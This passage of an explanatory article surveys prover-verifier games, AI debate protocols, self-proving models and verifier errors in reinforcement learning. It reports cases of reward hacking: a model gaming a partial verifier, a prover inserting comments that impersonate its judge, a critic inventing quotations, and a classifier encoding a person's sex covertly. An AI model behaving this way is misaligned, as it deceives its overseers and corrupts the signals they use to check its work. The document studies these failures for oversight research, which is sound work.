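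Questions are much more efficient when each one is likely to reveal an error. To check the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a verifier can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones. This takes far less arithmetic than recalculating the product, and a wrong product passes each check at most half the time. In the paper's example, a person using five such checks accepts a wrong product at most 3.3 percent of the time and a correct one at least 91 percent of the time. Recalculating the product once gives 6.2 and 94 percent, which misses the target of at most 5 percent false acceptance. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error, and under a more favourable assumption about the full calculation, recalculating also meets the targets for both false and correct acceptance.

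### When the answer depends on human judgement

Shamir's result assumes that the whole task has a mathematical definition. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain that the result doesn't extend to tasks that depend on an outside source, such as a person's judgement of each passage in a contract. If one wrong judgement among thousands could change the final answer, the verifier might have to check them all. Debate avoids this problem by adding a second prover, but it requires two equally able models, one of which is truthful.

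Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the task is *robust*, meaning the result stays the same when a small share of the judgements is wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover works through the entire task and sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of all the judgements it used, which prevents it from changing them later. The prover then shows that the final answer follows from these judgements, and the verifier asks a person to check a random sample of them.

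If the result stays correct even when 1 percent of the judgements are wrong, the sample needs 200 judgements, whether the task involves ten thousand or a million. The result can be false only if more than 1 percent are wrong, and in that case the sample would miss all the errors at most 13 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure lowers this risk.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That protects against mistakes by individual people, but some tasks are fragile for other reasons. A contract with one disastrous clause is bad even if the other 999 are fine, and a random sample of 200 clauses would miss the bad one 80 percent of the time.

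## What changes with a second prover or a fixed verifier?

The original game trains one prover, which is honest on some inputs and dishonest on others, against a verifier that learns. Other researchers have given the dishonest role to a separate prover, let two provers answer each other, or replaced the learned verifier with a program proved to be sound.

### A hostile prover that shows one feature

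In the *Merlin-Arthur classifiers* of Wäldchen and colleagues, the verifier, Arthur, has to classify an input such as an image but sees only a small part of it, called a feature. There are two provers: Merlin picks a feature that should lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana picks one that should lead him to a wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the feature, and he may answer "Don't know!"

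This option lets Arthur handle features that appear in both classes, such as the sky in the earlier example with boats and islands. If Morgana shows him one, he can decline to answer without a penalty.

Arthur's loss has one part for each prover:

(1 − γ) × −log p(right class | Merlin's feature) + γ × −log[p(right class | Morgana's feature) + p("Don't know!" | Morgana's feature)]

The weight γ determines how much resisting Morgana matters, and the researchers usually set it above 0.5. If Arthur gives the right class a probability of 0.1, "Don't know!" 0.7 and the wrong class 0.2, his logarithmic loss is 2.30 when the feature came from Merlin but only 0.22 when it came from Morgana.

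The resulting guarantee concerns the evidence as well as the verdict. Take a random image and the feature that Merlin shows for it. The *average precision* is the chance that another random image with the same feature belongs to the same class. If the two classes are equally common, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s)

Here ε_c is the completeness error, ε_s is the soundness error against this particular Morgana, and k is the ratio κ/α. The number κ is large when features that are spread over many images in one class are concentrated in a few images in the other. In the earlier set of fourteen fish and fruit images, κ is 6. The number α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on images that contain a feature Merlin could use.

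If ε_c is 5 percent and ε_s is 1 percent, the guaranteed precision is 94 percent for k = 1, 89 percent for k = 6 and 61 percent for k = 50. Anyone can measure the two errors on test data, but Wäldchen and colleagues say they can't currently confirm that κ is small for a given dataset. In their tests on handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound they calculated by assuming that κ and α don't lower it. The bound was close to the measured precision for large features but well below it for very small ones.

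They also tested whether a classifier could hide discrimination. They trained one on census data to accept only men, let Merlin show Arthur a single fact about each person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex.

| Weight on resisting Morgana | Penalty for showing sex | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | Merlin signals sex in code, by showing education for men and working hours for women |
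| 0.67 | 3.5 | Merlin shows sex despite the penalty, so the discrimination is visible |
| 0.67 | 10 | Merlin hides sex, but accuracy falls to 45 percent and the discrimination stops |

The code fails when Arthur has to resist Morgana, because she can show him a woman's education. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a company's hiring system with its own Morgana, which would have to be as capable as the company's Merlin. But the researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the data. When they left these in, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because being recorded as a husband is informative evidence that someone is a man.

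### Two provers who answer each other

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018, in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each can attack the other's claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function's steps, the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can check which version the program uses without reading the rest of the code.

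In *consultancy*, by contrast, a single model argues for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong, and the judge sees no opposing case. Kirchner and colleagues' game resembles consultancy with a single message and a judge trained on past deceptions.

Hammond and Adam-Day summarise two 2024 studies that compared debate with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate across several tasks, but that debate added little to what the judge could do alone. They suggested that this was partly because they hadn't trained the models to debate. Arnesen and colleagues did train their models, on question answering, and this made the judge more accurate in debate but not in consultancy. This may be because training also makes a consultant better at defending wrong answers, while a debater's opponent improves along with it. In Hammond and Adam-Day's own code-checking experiment,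 however, questioning a single prover worked better than debate.

A judge can also reach the right verdict in a debate without seeing informative evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues construct an example from pairs of numbers. Category A includes (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and category B includes (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6). Each debater reveals one number and its position. A 3 in the first position gives no information about the category, because both (3, 4) in A and (3, 2) in B start with 3.

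But suppose the honest debater always reveals the smaller number, and the judge always picks the pair with the largest total that fits what the debaters have shown. For (3, 4), the honest debater reveals the 3, and the judge picks (3, 4) over (3, 2). If the opponent reveals the 4, that only confirms the choice. A Merlin-Arthur classifier couldn't rely on this rule, because given (3, 2), Morgana could show Arthur only the 3, and he would wrongly choose (3, 4).

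### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know the argument has a flaw but neither can find it.

One example uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is composite without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that each one contains no factor. Nine of these ten claims are true. The honest debater has to challenge one, but identifying the false claim would mean finding a factor, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for such numbers. A random guess is right one time in ten. The dishonest debater can then split that range into ten more, so the chance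 of following the flaw through two rounds is one in a hundred.

If the number really were prime, an honest debater could make the same argument. The judge therefore can't reject every argument of this kind without rejecting some good ones. Barnes had encountered this problem in experiments with human debaters.

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part. This gives up debate's main advantage, that the debaters have to expand only the part in dispute.

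### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposed a different remedy. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and a human judges the last round.

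In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each of Alice's claims a probability of 0.9. Suppose Alice says the estimate for one claim is too low, and the judge can check that claim directly. Her reward is the claim's truth value, 1 or 0, minus Bob's estimate. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is.

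In earlier rounds, before the judge checks anything, Alice is rewarded for predicting how Bob's estimates for the subclaims will conflict with his previous estimate for the whole claim. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice can recover her losses once Bob, or finally the judge, gives the right answer.

An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is too delicate. Suppose she gives a correct proof with a hundred necessary steps. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He then gives each step a 0.99 probability of being correct and the conclusion a probability of zero. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice has little error to point out in any of them.

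The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The hundred-step proof has ρ = 100. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4 however many studies there are. The protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, because Bob can defeat unstable arguments whether they are right or wrong.

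Bob may still need a lot of computation. The bound on his computation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in its main theorem. The three researchers who found and corrected the error are now co-authors.

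*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to pursue. Suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her. One misdescribed paper could reverse that majority, so Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive. If she says instead that 66 papers support her, when most of the 99 are really against her, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of those 66. Bob can then pick one of them at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching her.

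With three such rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice in each debate, and about a 96 percent chance of catching her at least once in 200 debates. A full check would cover 99³ subclaims, or nearly a million. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each individual question, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's judgements but no information about how they reach them.

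### Does this solve Barnes's problem?

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She said the new protocol didn't solve her original examples. She also thought the stability condition was very strong, because it excludes proofs that need every step to be correct.

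Irving agreed with her assessment and said he hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to reveal obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, another participant, thought the result should matter to most people who knew about the obfuscation problem, since they might not have realised that it need only threaten completeness. The two positions are compatible because the protocol offers a way to keep a dishonest debater from gaining from obfuscation but leaves open how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that such arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but say it is an open question how often people can find them.

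Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have similar knowledge and abilities, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. This makes debate more restrictive than the original prover-verifier game, which is meant to let a weak player check a strong one, because in debate only the judge can be weak.

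### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on this game. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, and debated answers to questions about long passages. Larger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and updated the prover with reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

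Neither improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also showed no steady progress. Guan and Hou report that four assumptions of the theory failed:

- the estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate;
- the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support;
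- the prover did not learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes;
- the judge's verdicts were noisy, so rewards were only weakly related to the truth.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and how gradient-based training works, and say that the failures are structural rather than a result of scale. They also say that their results don't refute the protocol, and list small models and short debates among the limitations. The case for a structural cause is weak because the prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, so the experiment can't show how the incentives would affect a prover that does learn. Guan and Hou also didn't measure obfuscation. Their results do show that these models lacked the skill of breaking a claim into relevant subclaims, which the theory takes for granted.

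### A verifier that people write

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, remove the need to train a judge. People write the verifier as an ordinary program and prove that it is sound, and only the prover learns. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then tries to convince this program that the answer is right. (A version of the paper appeared at the 2025 NeurIPS conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.)

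The title of the conference version refers to the difference between a model's average accuracy and the correctness of a particular answer. If a model is right 99 percent of the time, its user still can't tell from that figure whether a particular answer is wrong. A sound verifier gives the user a way to check each answer, so training only has to make the model good at supplying proofs.

Amit and colleagues tested this with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 it is 6, and the proof is a pair of numbers, −1 and 3, for which −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not produce a proof, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

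The researchers trained a network with 6.7 million parameters, small by current standards, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In *transcript learning*, the network learns to imitate examples that contain the two numbers, the answer and a valid proof. *Annotated* transcripts also include intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor. For 84 and 30, these steps would include 84 − 2 × 30 = 24 and 30 − 24 = 6. The proof follows from these equations.

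| Training examples | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Without the intermediate steps, the model gave many right answers that it couldn't prove, and a user relying on the verifier would have had to discard them. With the steps, it could prove nearly all of its right answers. It also learned to do more than copy the steps. When the researchers included only the first few, it still proved more answers than there were pairs needing only that many steps.

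Proving answers lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, far less than the legibility tax in the language-model experiments, but this task is much easier. Euclid's algorithm is fast, so the verifier could have found the divisor itself. The experiment shows that a network can learn to satisfy a strict verifier, but not that a weak verifier can benefit from abilities it lacks. Imitation also requires someone to supply valid proofs for the training examples. Amit and colleagues describe an alternative in which the model learns from its own attempts when the verifier accepts them, but it must already succeed some of the time.

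### A generator that stays fixed

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a verifier to check each reasoning step of a fixed generator, the model that writes solutions. If the verifier rejects a step, the generator tries again.

Checking each step with a verifier can turn a weak generator into a strong one. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the generator gets each one right 20 percent of the time. Its chance of getting all ten right unaided is about one in ten million. With a perfect verifier and up to thirty attempts per step, the chance is about 99 percent.

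Accepting wrong steps does more harm here than rejecting correct ones. If the verifier rejects half of the correct steps but accepts no wrong ones, the generator needs about twice as many attempts, but every accepted step is still right. The generator proposes four wrong steps for every right one, so if the verifier accepts all correct steps and 1 percent of the wrong ones, about a third of the finished solutions will contain a wrong step.

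Balcan and colleagues therefore limit how many soundness mistakes the verifier may make and ask how few completeness mistakes it can then make. They derive the exact trade-off for any set of rules that the verifier might learn. In some cases, allowing one more soundness mistake avoids an arbitrarily large number of completeness mistakes, so requiring perfect soundness can lead to many more completeness mistakes.

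These guarantees hold for any sequence of solutions, including ones chosen in response to the verifier's earlier decisions. But they limit the total number of mistakes during learning, so they don't guarantee that the verifier is right about a particular step. They also assume that the right checking rule is among those the verifier can learn, and that an expert points out the first wrong step in each solution. If each problem has few correct solutions, a complete list of them can replace the expert.

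A fixed verifier offers real soundness, but only for tasks where someone already knows a proof system. Amit and colleagues point out that models writing computer-checkable proofs in formal languages such as Lean fit this scheme. No comparable program exists for deciding whether a summary is fair or a research plan is sensible. Developers can train a verifier for such tasks without knowing a proof system, and Hammond and Adam-Day expect this approach to scale better. However, nobody can guarantee that a trained verifier is sound beyond the inputs and provers it has been tested on.

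## Can the game be used where no one knows the right answer?

Prover-verifier games are meant to help people judge answers they could not have found themselves. Yet Kirchner and colleagues trained their models on problems with known answers, or *ground-truth labels*. The labels determine which solution in each pair the verifier should score higher and whether a prover's answer suits its role. The researchers also needed the labels to decide when to end a round.

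Without labels, training could still reward the prover for being convincing, but it could not reward one role for right answers and the other for wrong ones.

The original yes-or-no game needs labels only for the verifier, since its prover always argues for "yes". Hammond and Adam-Day also assume that the verifier has labelled examples and must use them to learn a strategy that works on any input. The decoupled game in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* uses labels to train the verifier and also gives the sneaky translator the right answer.

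After training, the models can write and score solutions without labels. Developers could therefore train them on questions with known answers and then use them on questions no one knows the answer to, if what the models learned carries over.

### Training on known answers and using the result elsewhere

Kirchner and colleagues suggest this approach for fields where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They expect that training on a varied set of fields would help checkability carry over to other fields, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

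One difficulty is that labelled questions tend to be easier than unlabelled ones, since people usually know an answer because somebody could find it or check it. The errors may differ too. A verifier trained on school maths can learn to redo multiplications, but that training wouldn't teach it to check whether a summary of a contract misleads by leaving out a clause.

A verifier could also do well on one set of questions but no better than chance on a harder set. A developer who had tested it only on the first set would need labels for the harder set to discover the failure.

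Researchers could test the idea by training on easy problems, then measuring soundness on hard problems whose labels they had kept out of training. This would show whether answers stay checkable as problems get harder, but not whether they would in another field.

### Agreement between answers

For problems without a trusted answer, Kirchner and colleagues propose two substitute signals, consistency and convincingness. To use consistency, developers could ask a model the same question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. This works well if the model's wrong answers vary, because no single wrong answer is then likely to be the most common.

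Some mistakes recur every time a model answers the same question. Suppose a model answers 200 questions eight times each and gives the same answer every time to 140 of them, but 12 of those 140 answers are wrong. If developers used the 140 answers as labels, the helpful prover would get a higher reward for repeating the 12 mistakes than for correcting them, and the verifier would learn to prefer solutions that contained them. The other 60 questions would have no labels, though the model probably needs checking most on those.

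Agreement between different models could remove some of these errors, but only where the models make different mistakes.

### What a prover does with a verifier's mistakes

Convincingness is easier to obtain, since the verifier can score any solution. But when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover for convincingness alone, it eventually gave mostly wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how this can happen. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides the reward.)

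They consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but it may raise q as well. If p goes from 60 to 90 percent while q goes from 20 to 50 percent, the reward rises by half, but the share of correct answers falls from 48 to 45 percent. In general, correctness falls whenever

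p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises)

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on q. First, training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to how common they already are. Second, the same weights produce all the answers, so an adjustment that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted errors even more likely, or make them less likely and offset the first influence.

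The outcome therefore depends on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a simple simulation, correctness improved throughout training when that share was 10 percent, improved and then declined when it was 30 percent, and declined from the beginning when it was 50 percent.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could get its answer accepted by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on a mixture of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were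 correct.

The hint made cheating unusually easy, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often such a collapse would happen in practice. But it shows how misleading the reward can be, because anyone who watched only the acceptance rate would have thought training had succeeded.

More careful monitoring might not help. Moya and colleagues prove that even someone with a complete record of the prompts, answers, verdicts and weights can't, in general, tell whether accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the verifier gives the same verdicts in two cases, but all the answers it accepts are correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the verdicts, so it proceeds identically in both cases and leaves the same record. For a similar reason, no correction based on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking losing correct answers.

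Their remedy is to *audit* some of the accepted answers by finding out whether they are correct. Training then lowers the probability of the errors the audits found, but removes the part of that adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts as many answers as before and fewer of them are wrong, more of them must be correct.

| Training on the digit task | Correct answers to new prompts |
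|---|---|
| Verifier's reward alone | 2.2% |
| With an audit of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With an audit of every accepted answer | 97.2% |

Unlike in this setting, the verifier in a prover-verifier game retrains after each round on solutions that fooled it, but it can do so only because labels identify those solutions as wrong. Audits could reduce the work the game requires in fields where experts can establish the truth with enough effort, for example by checking a long program. They would not help where nobody could carry them out.

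### A critic in place of labels

A second model might supply some of the missing information by pointing out errors to the verifier. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdict provides the reward. The researchers used labels only to measure the results, except in a comparison run.

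One model writes a solution as Alice and a critique of that solution as Bob. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes for "right", and Bob's is the share for "wrong". The judge is never retrained, so unlike the verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game, it can't learn from its errors.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
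|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, Alice's accuracy fell after this peak even as her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to the peak for much longer. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two-point gain, because a developer without labels can't see when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training.

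When Alice had no critic, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained these comments, and by 60 percent nearly all did. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these habits when Bob took part, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

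Bob could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers therefore required critiques to be 50 to 150 words long, which kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also report that in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose while critics misled the judge with spurious objections.

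When the judge was weaker and could not reason before answering, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. The judge's accuracy stayed higher when Alice could reply, although she too resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations.

In a separate test, the researchers used labels to train Bob either to classify solutions or to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Bob learned to classify accurately but made slow progress at convincing the judge, so a critic that can recognise an error may still fail to communicate it.

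These results are consistent with the limits that Moya and colleagues proved. Verdicts alone can't guarantee correctness, but a critic can still improve the verdicts in practice. Kenton and colleagues could detect this improvement only because they had labels. Their judge could also solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so its verdicts didn't depend entirely on the arguments. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to detect in subjective fields.

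### Models that grade written proofs

Many maths problems ask for a proof instead of a number, so there is no final answer to compare with a label. Experts can grade proofs, but not at the scale that training requires. The mathematician Terence Tao said of long proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer tasks*.

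The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to do the grading. As *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes, the developers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs. Experts then graded a sample of them:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or gap.

The verifier learned to write an assessment and predict the expert's grade. Its reward was one minus the difference between its grade and the expert's, so if it gave 0.5 to a proof that the expert had graded 0, its reward was 0.5.

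This reward had a loophole, because the verifier could predict a low grade correctly while citing faults that didn't exist. The developers therefore had experts rate some of its assessments and used those ratings to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults are real and whether they justify the grade. When they added its score to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades remained as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, some of it may reflect the verifier adapting to this particular judge.

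As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new grades to learn from. The developers gradually automated the grading. The verifier assesses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks any faults it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the assessments with the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. The developers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human grading, and the developers report that its grades agreed well with experts' grades.

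Repeated assessment works only for faults that the verifier can sometimes detect. Suppose it reads a proof 64 times and each reading is independent.

| Chance of noticing the fault in one reading | Chance that all 64 readings miss it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% |

If the verifier never notices a fault in a proof, the proof gets a grade of 1, and the next verifier trains on that grade. This part of the method has the same weakness as using agreement between answers as a label.

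The finished system generated and revised many proofs of each problem, stopping early if one passed all 64 assessments. Experts graded its best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On the problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. A trained grader is therefore useful at this level even without a reference solution, but these results don't show whether it would remain reliable on problems too hard for the experts.

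The method differs from a prover-verifier game in two main ways. First, no model is rewarded for writing wrong proofs that pass, so deceptive errors enter the training data only if the proof writer happens to produce them while being trained to get higher grades. A sneaky prover would be trained to produce them, but rewarding it would require an independent way to tell that a proof is wrong. Second, the verifier is no weaker than the writer, because each round's writer starts from the verifier's weights. The results therefore show that a model can grade work by a model of similar ability, which is easier than grading work by a stronger model, the task prover-verifier games were designed for.

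### Conclusions that are hard to put into words

Some fields have plenty of labelled examples but few arguments explaining why the labels are correct. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain in words why the face belongs to a particular person.

A photo album with names would provide all the labels that the game needs. But the helpful prover might write that two photographs show the same person because both have a narrow chin and close-set eyes. That description would fit many people, so the sneaky prover could write the same about two photographs of different people. The verifier would have to learn to ignore such descriptions, and it would then reject most true matches along with the false ones.

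A prover can also show the verifier visual evidence. Provers in Merlin-Arthur classifiers show the verifier part of an image, and a prover could similarly point to a scar visible in both photographs. This would help only if the photographs contain such a detail. If the match depends on overall resemblance, the verifier has to be able to recognize it without the prover's help.

Questions of taste or value raise a different difficulty. Kirchner and colleagues say that their method can handle any task with a finite set of final answers, and they would like to extend it to data on human preferences. But a preference label records only which of two replies someone chose. A verifier trained on such labels would learn to predict that choice, and the helpful prover would learn to argue for it, even when the person had chosen badly. The protocol could then be sound with respect to the labels and still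 mislead its users.

### The risk of training persuasive models

Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games, including their own, train a powerful model, at least in part, to mislead a weaker one, and that this training could lead to the manipulation of people. The concern applies even when labels are available, since the labels in Kirchner and colleagues' game let the developers reward deception precisely.

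The main reply is that a verifier can't learn to resist subtle errors unless its training includes some. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could also supply flawed solutions for training models that criticise other models' work. Developers could use the sneaky prover for both purposes and release only the helpful prover and the verifier.

In the 2024 experiment, however, the helpful and sneaky provers were a single model with different instructions. If that model were released, anyone who could give it the sneaky instructions might get the sneaky behaviour. Developers could avoid this by training two separate models, though Kenton and colleagues point out that separate weights for their two players would double the memory required. Developers could also use the helpful prover's solutions to train a new model that had never played the sneaky role.

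If the sneaky and helpful provers share weights, the sneaky one's behaviour could affect the helpful one even if the sneaky one is kept private. Kenton and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned to exploit their rewards became misaligned more broadly. Being told to write wrong solutions may affect a model differently from discovering a way to cheat. Kirchner and colleagues did not study how their provers behaved outside maths.

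Leaving out the sneaky role doesn't remove the risk either. Nobody told Alice to impersonate the judge, but she learned to because it raised her reward. With an explicit sneaky role, developers know which solutions to distrust and can train the verifier on them.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers but left her reward unchanged. She followed the instruction at first, then learned to ignore it and solve the problems correctly, because correct answers earned more votes. This suggests that the reward matters more than the instructions. It offers little reassurance about the sneaky prover, which is rewarded for following its instructions and so gets better at deceiving the verifier as training continues.

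### Use by AI companies

OpenAI presented its 2024 work as research and did not say that it used the game to train its products. It said it expected such methods to be instrumental in developing trustworthy systems, but that it had tested them on only one dataset and still needed labels.

OpenAI's later descriptions of its training are too general to show whether it used a sneaky prover. Alexander Wei, a member of the team behind its maths olympiad model, told Scientific American that reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said in the same interview that proofs are harder to evaluate than numerical answers. The Decoder reported that another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said the reinforcement learning system behind the olympiad model had also helped train ChatGPT Agent. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's reasoning models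 learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

The Information called "universal verifiers" OpenAI's secret weapon in an August 2025 headline. But a verifier that works in many fields need not come from a prover-verifier game. Developers could train one on expert grades, as DeepSeek did, or use an existing model as the judge. DeepSeek's own account is clearer evidence of adoption than the headline, but it describes a released model trained against a learned grader, with no opponent rewarded for fooling the grader.
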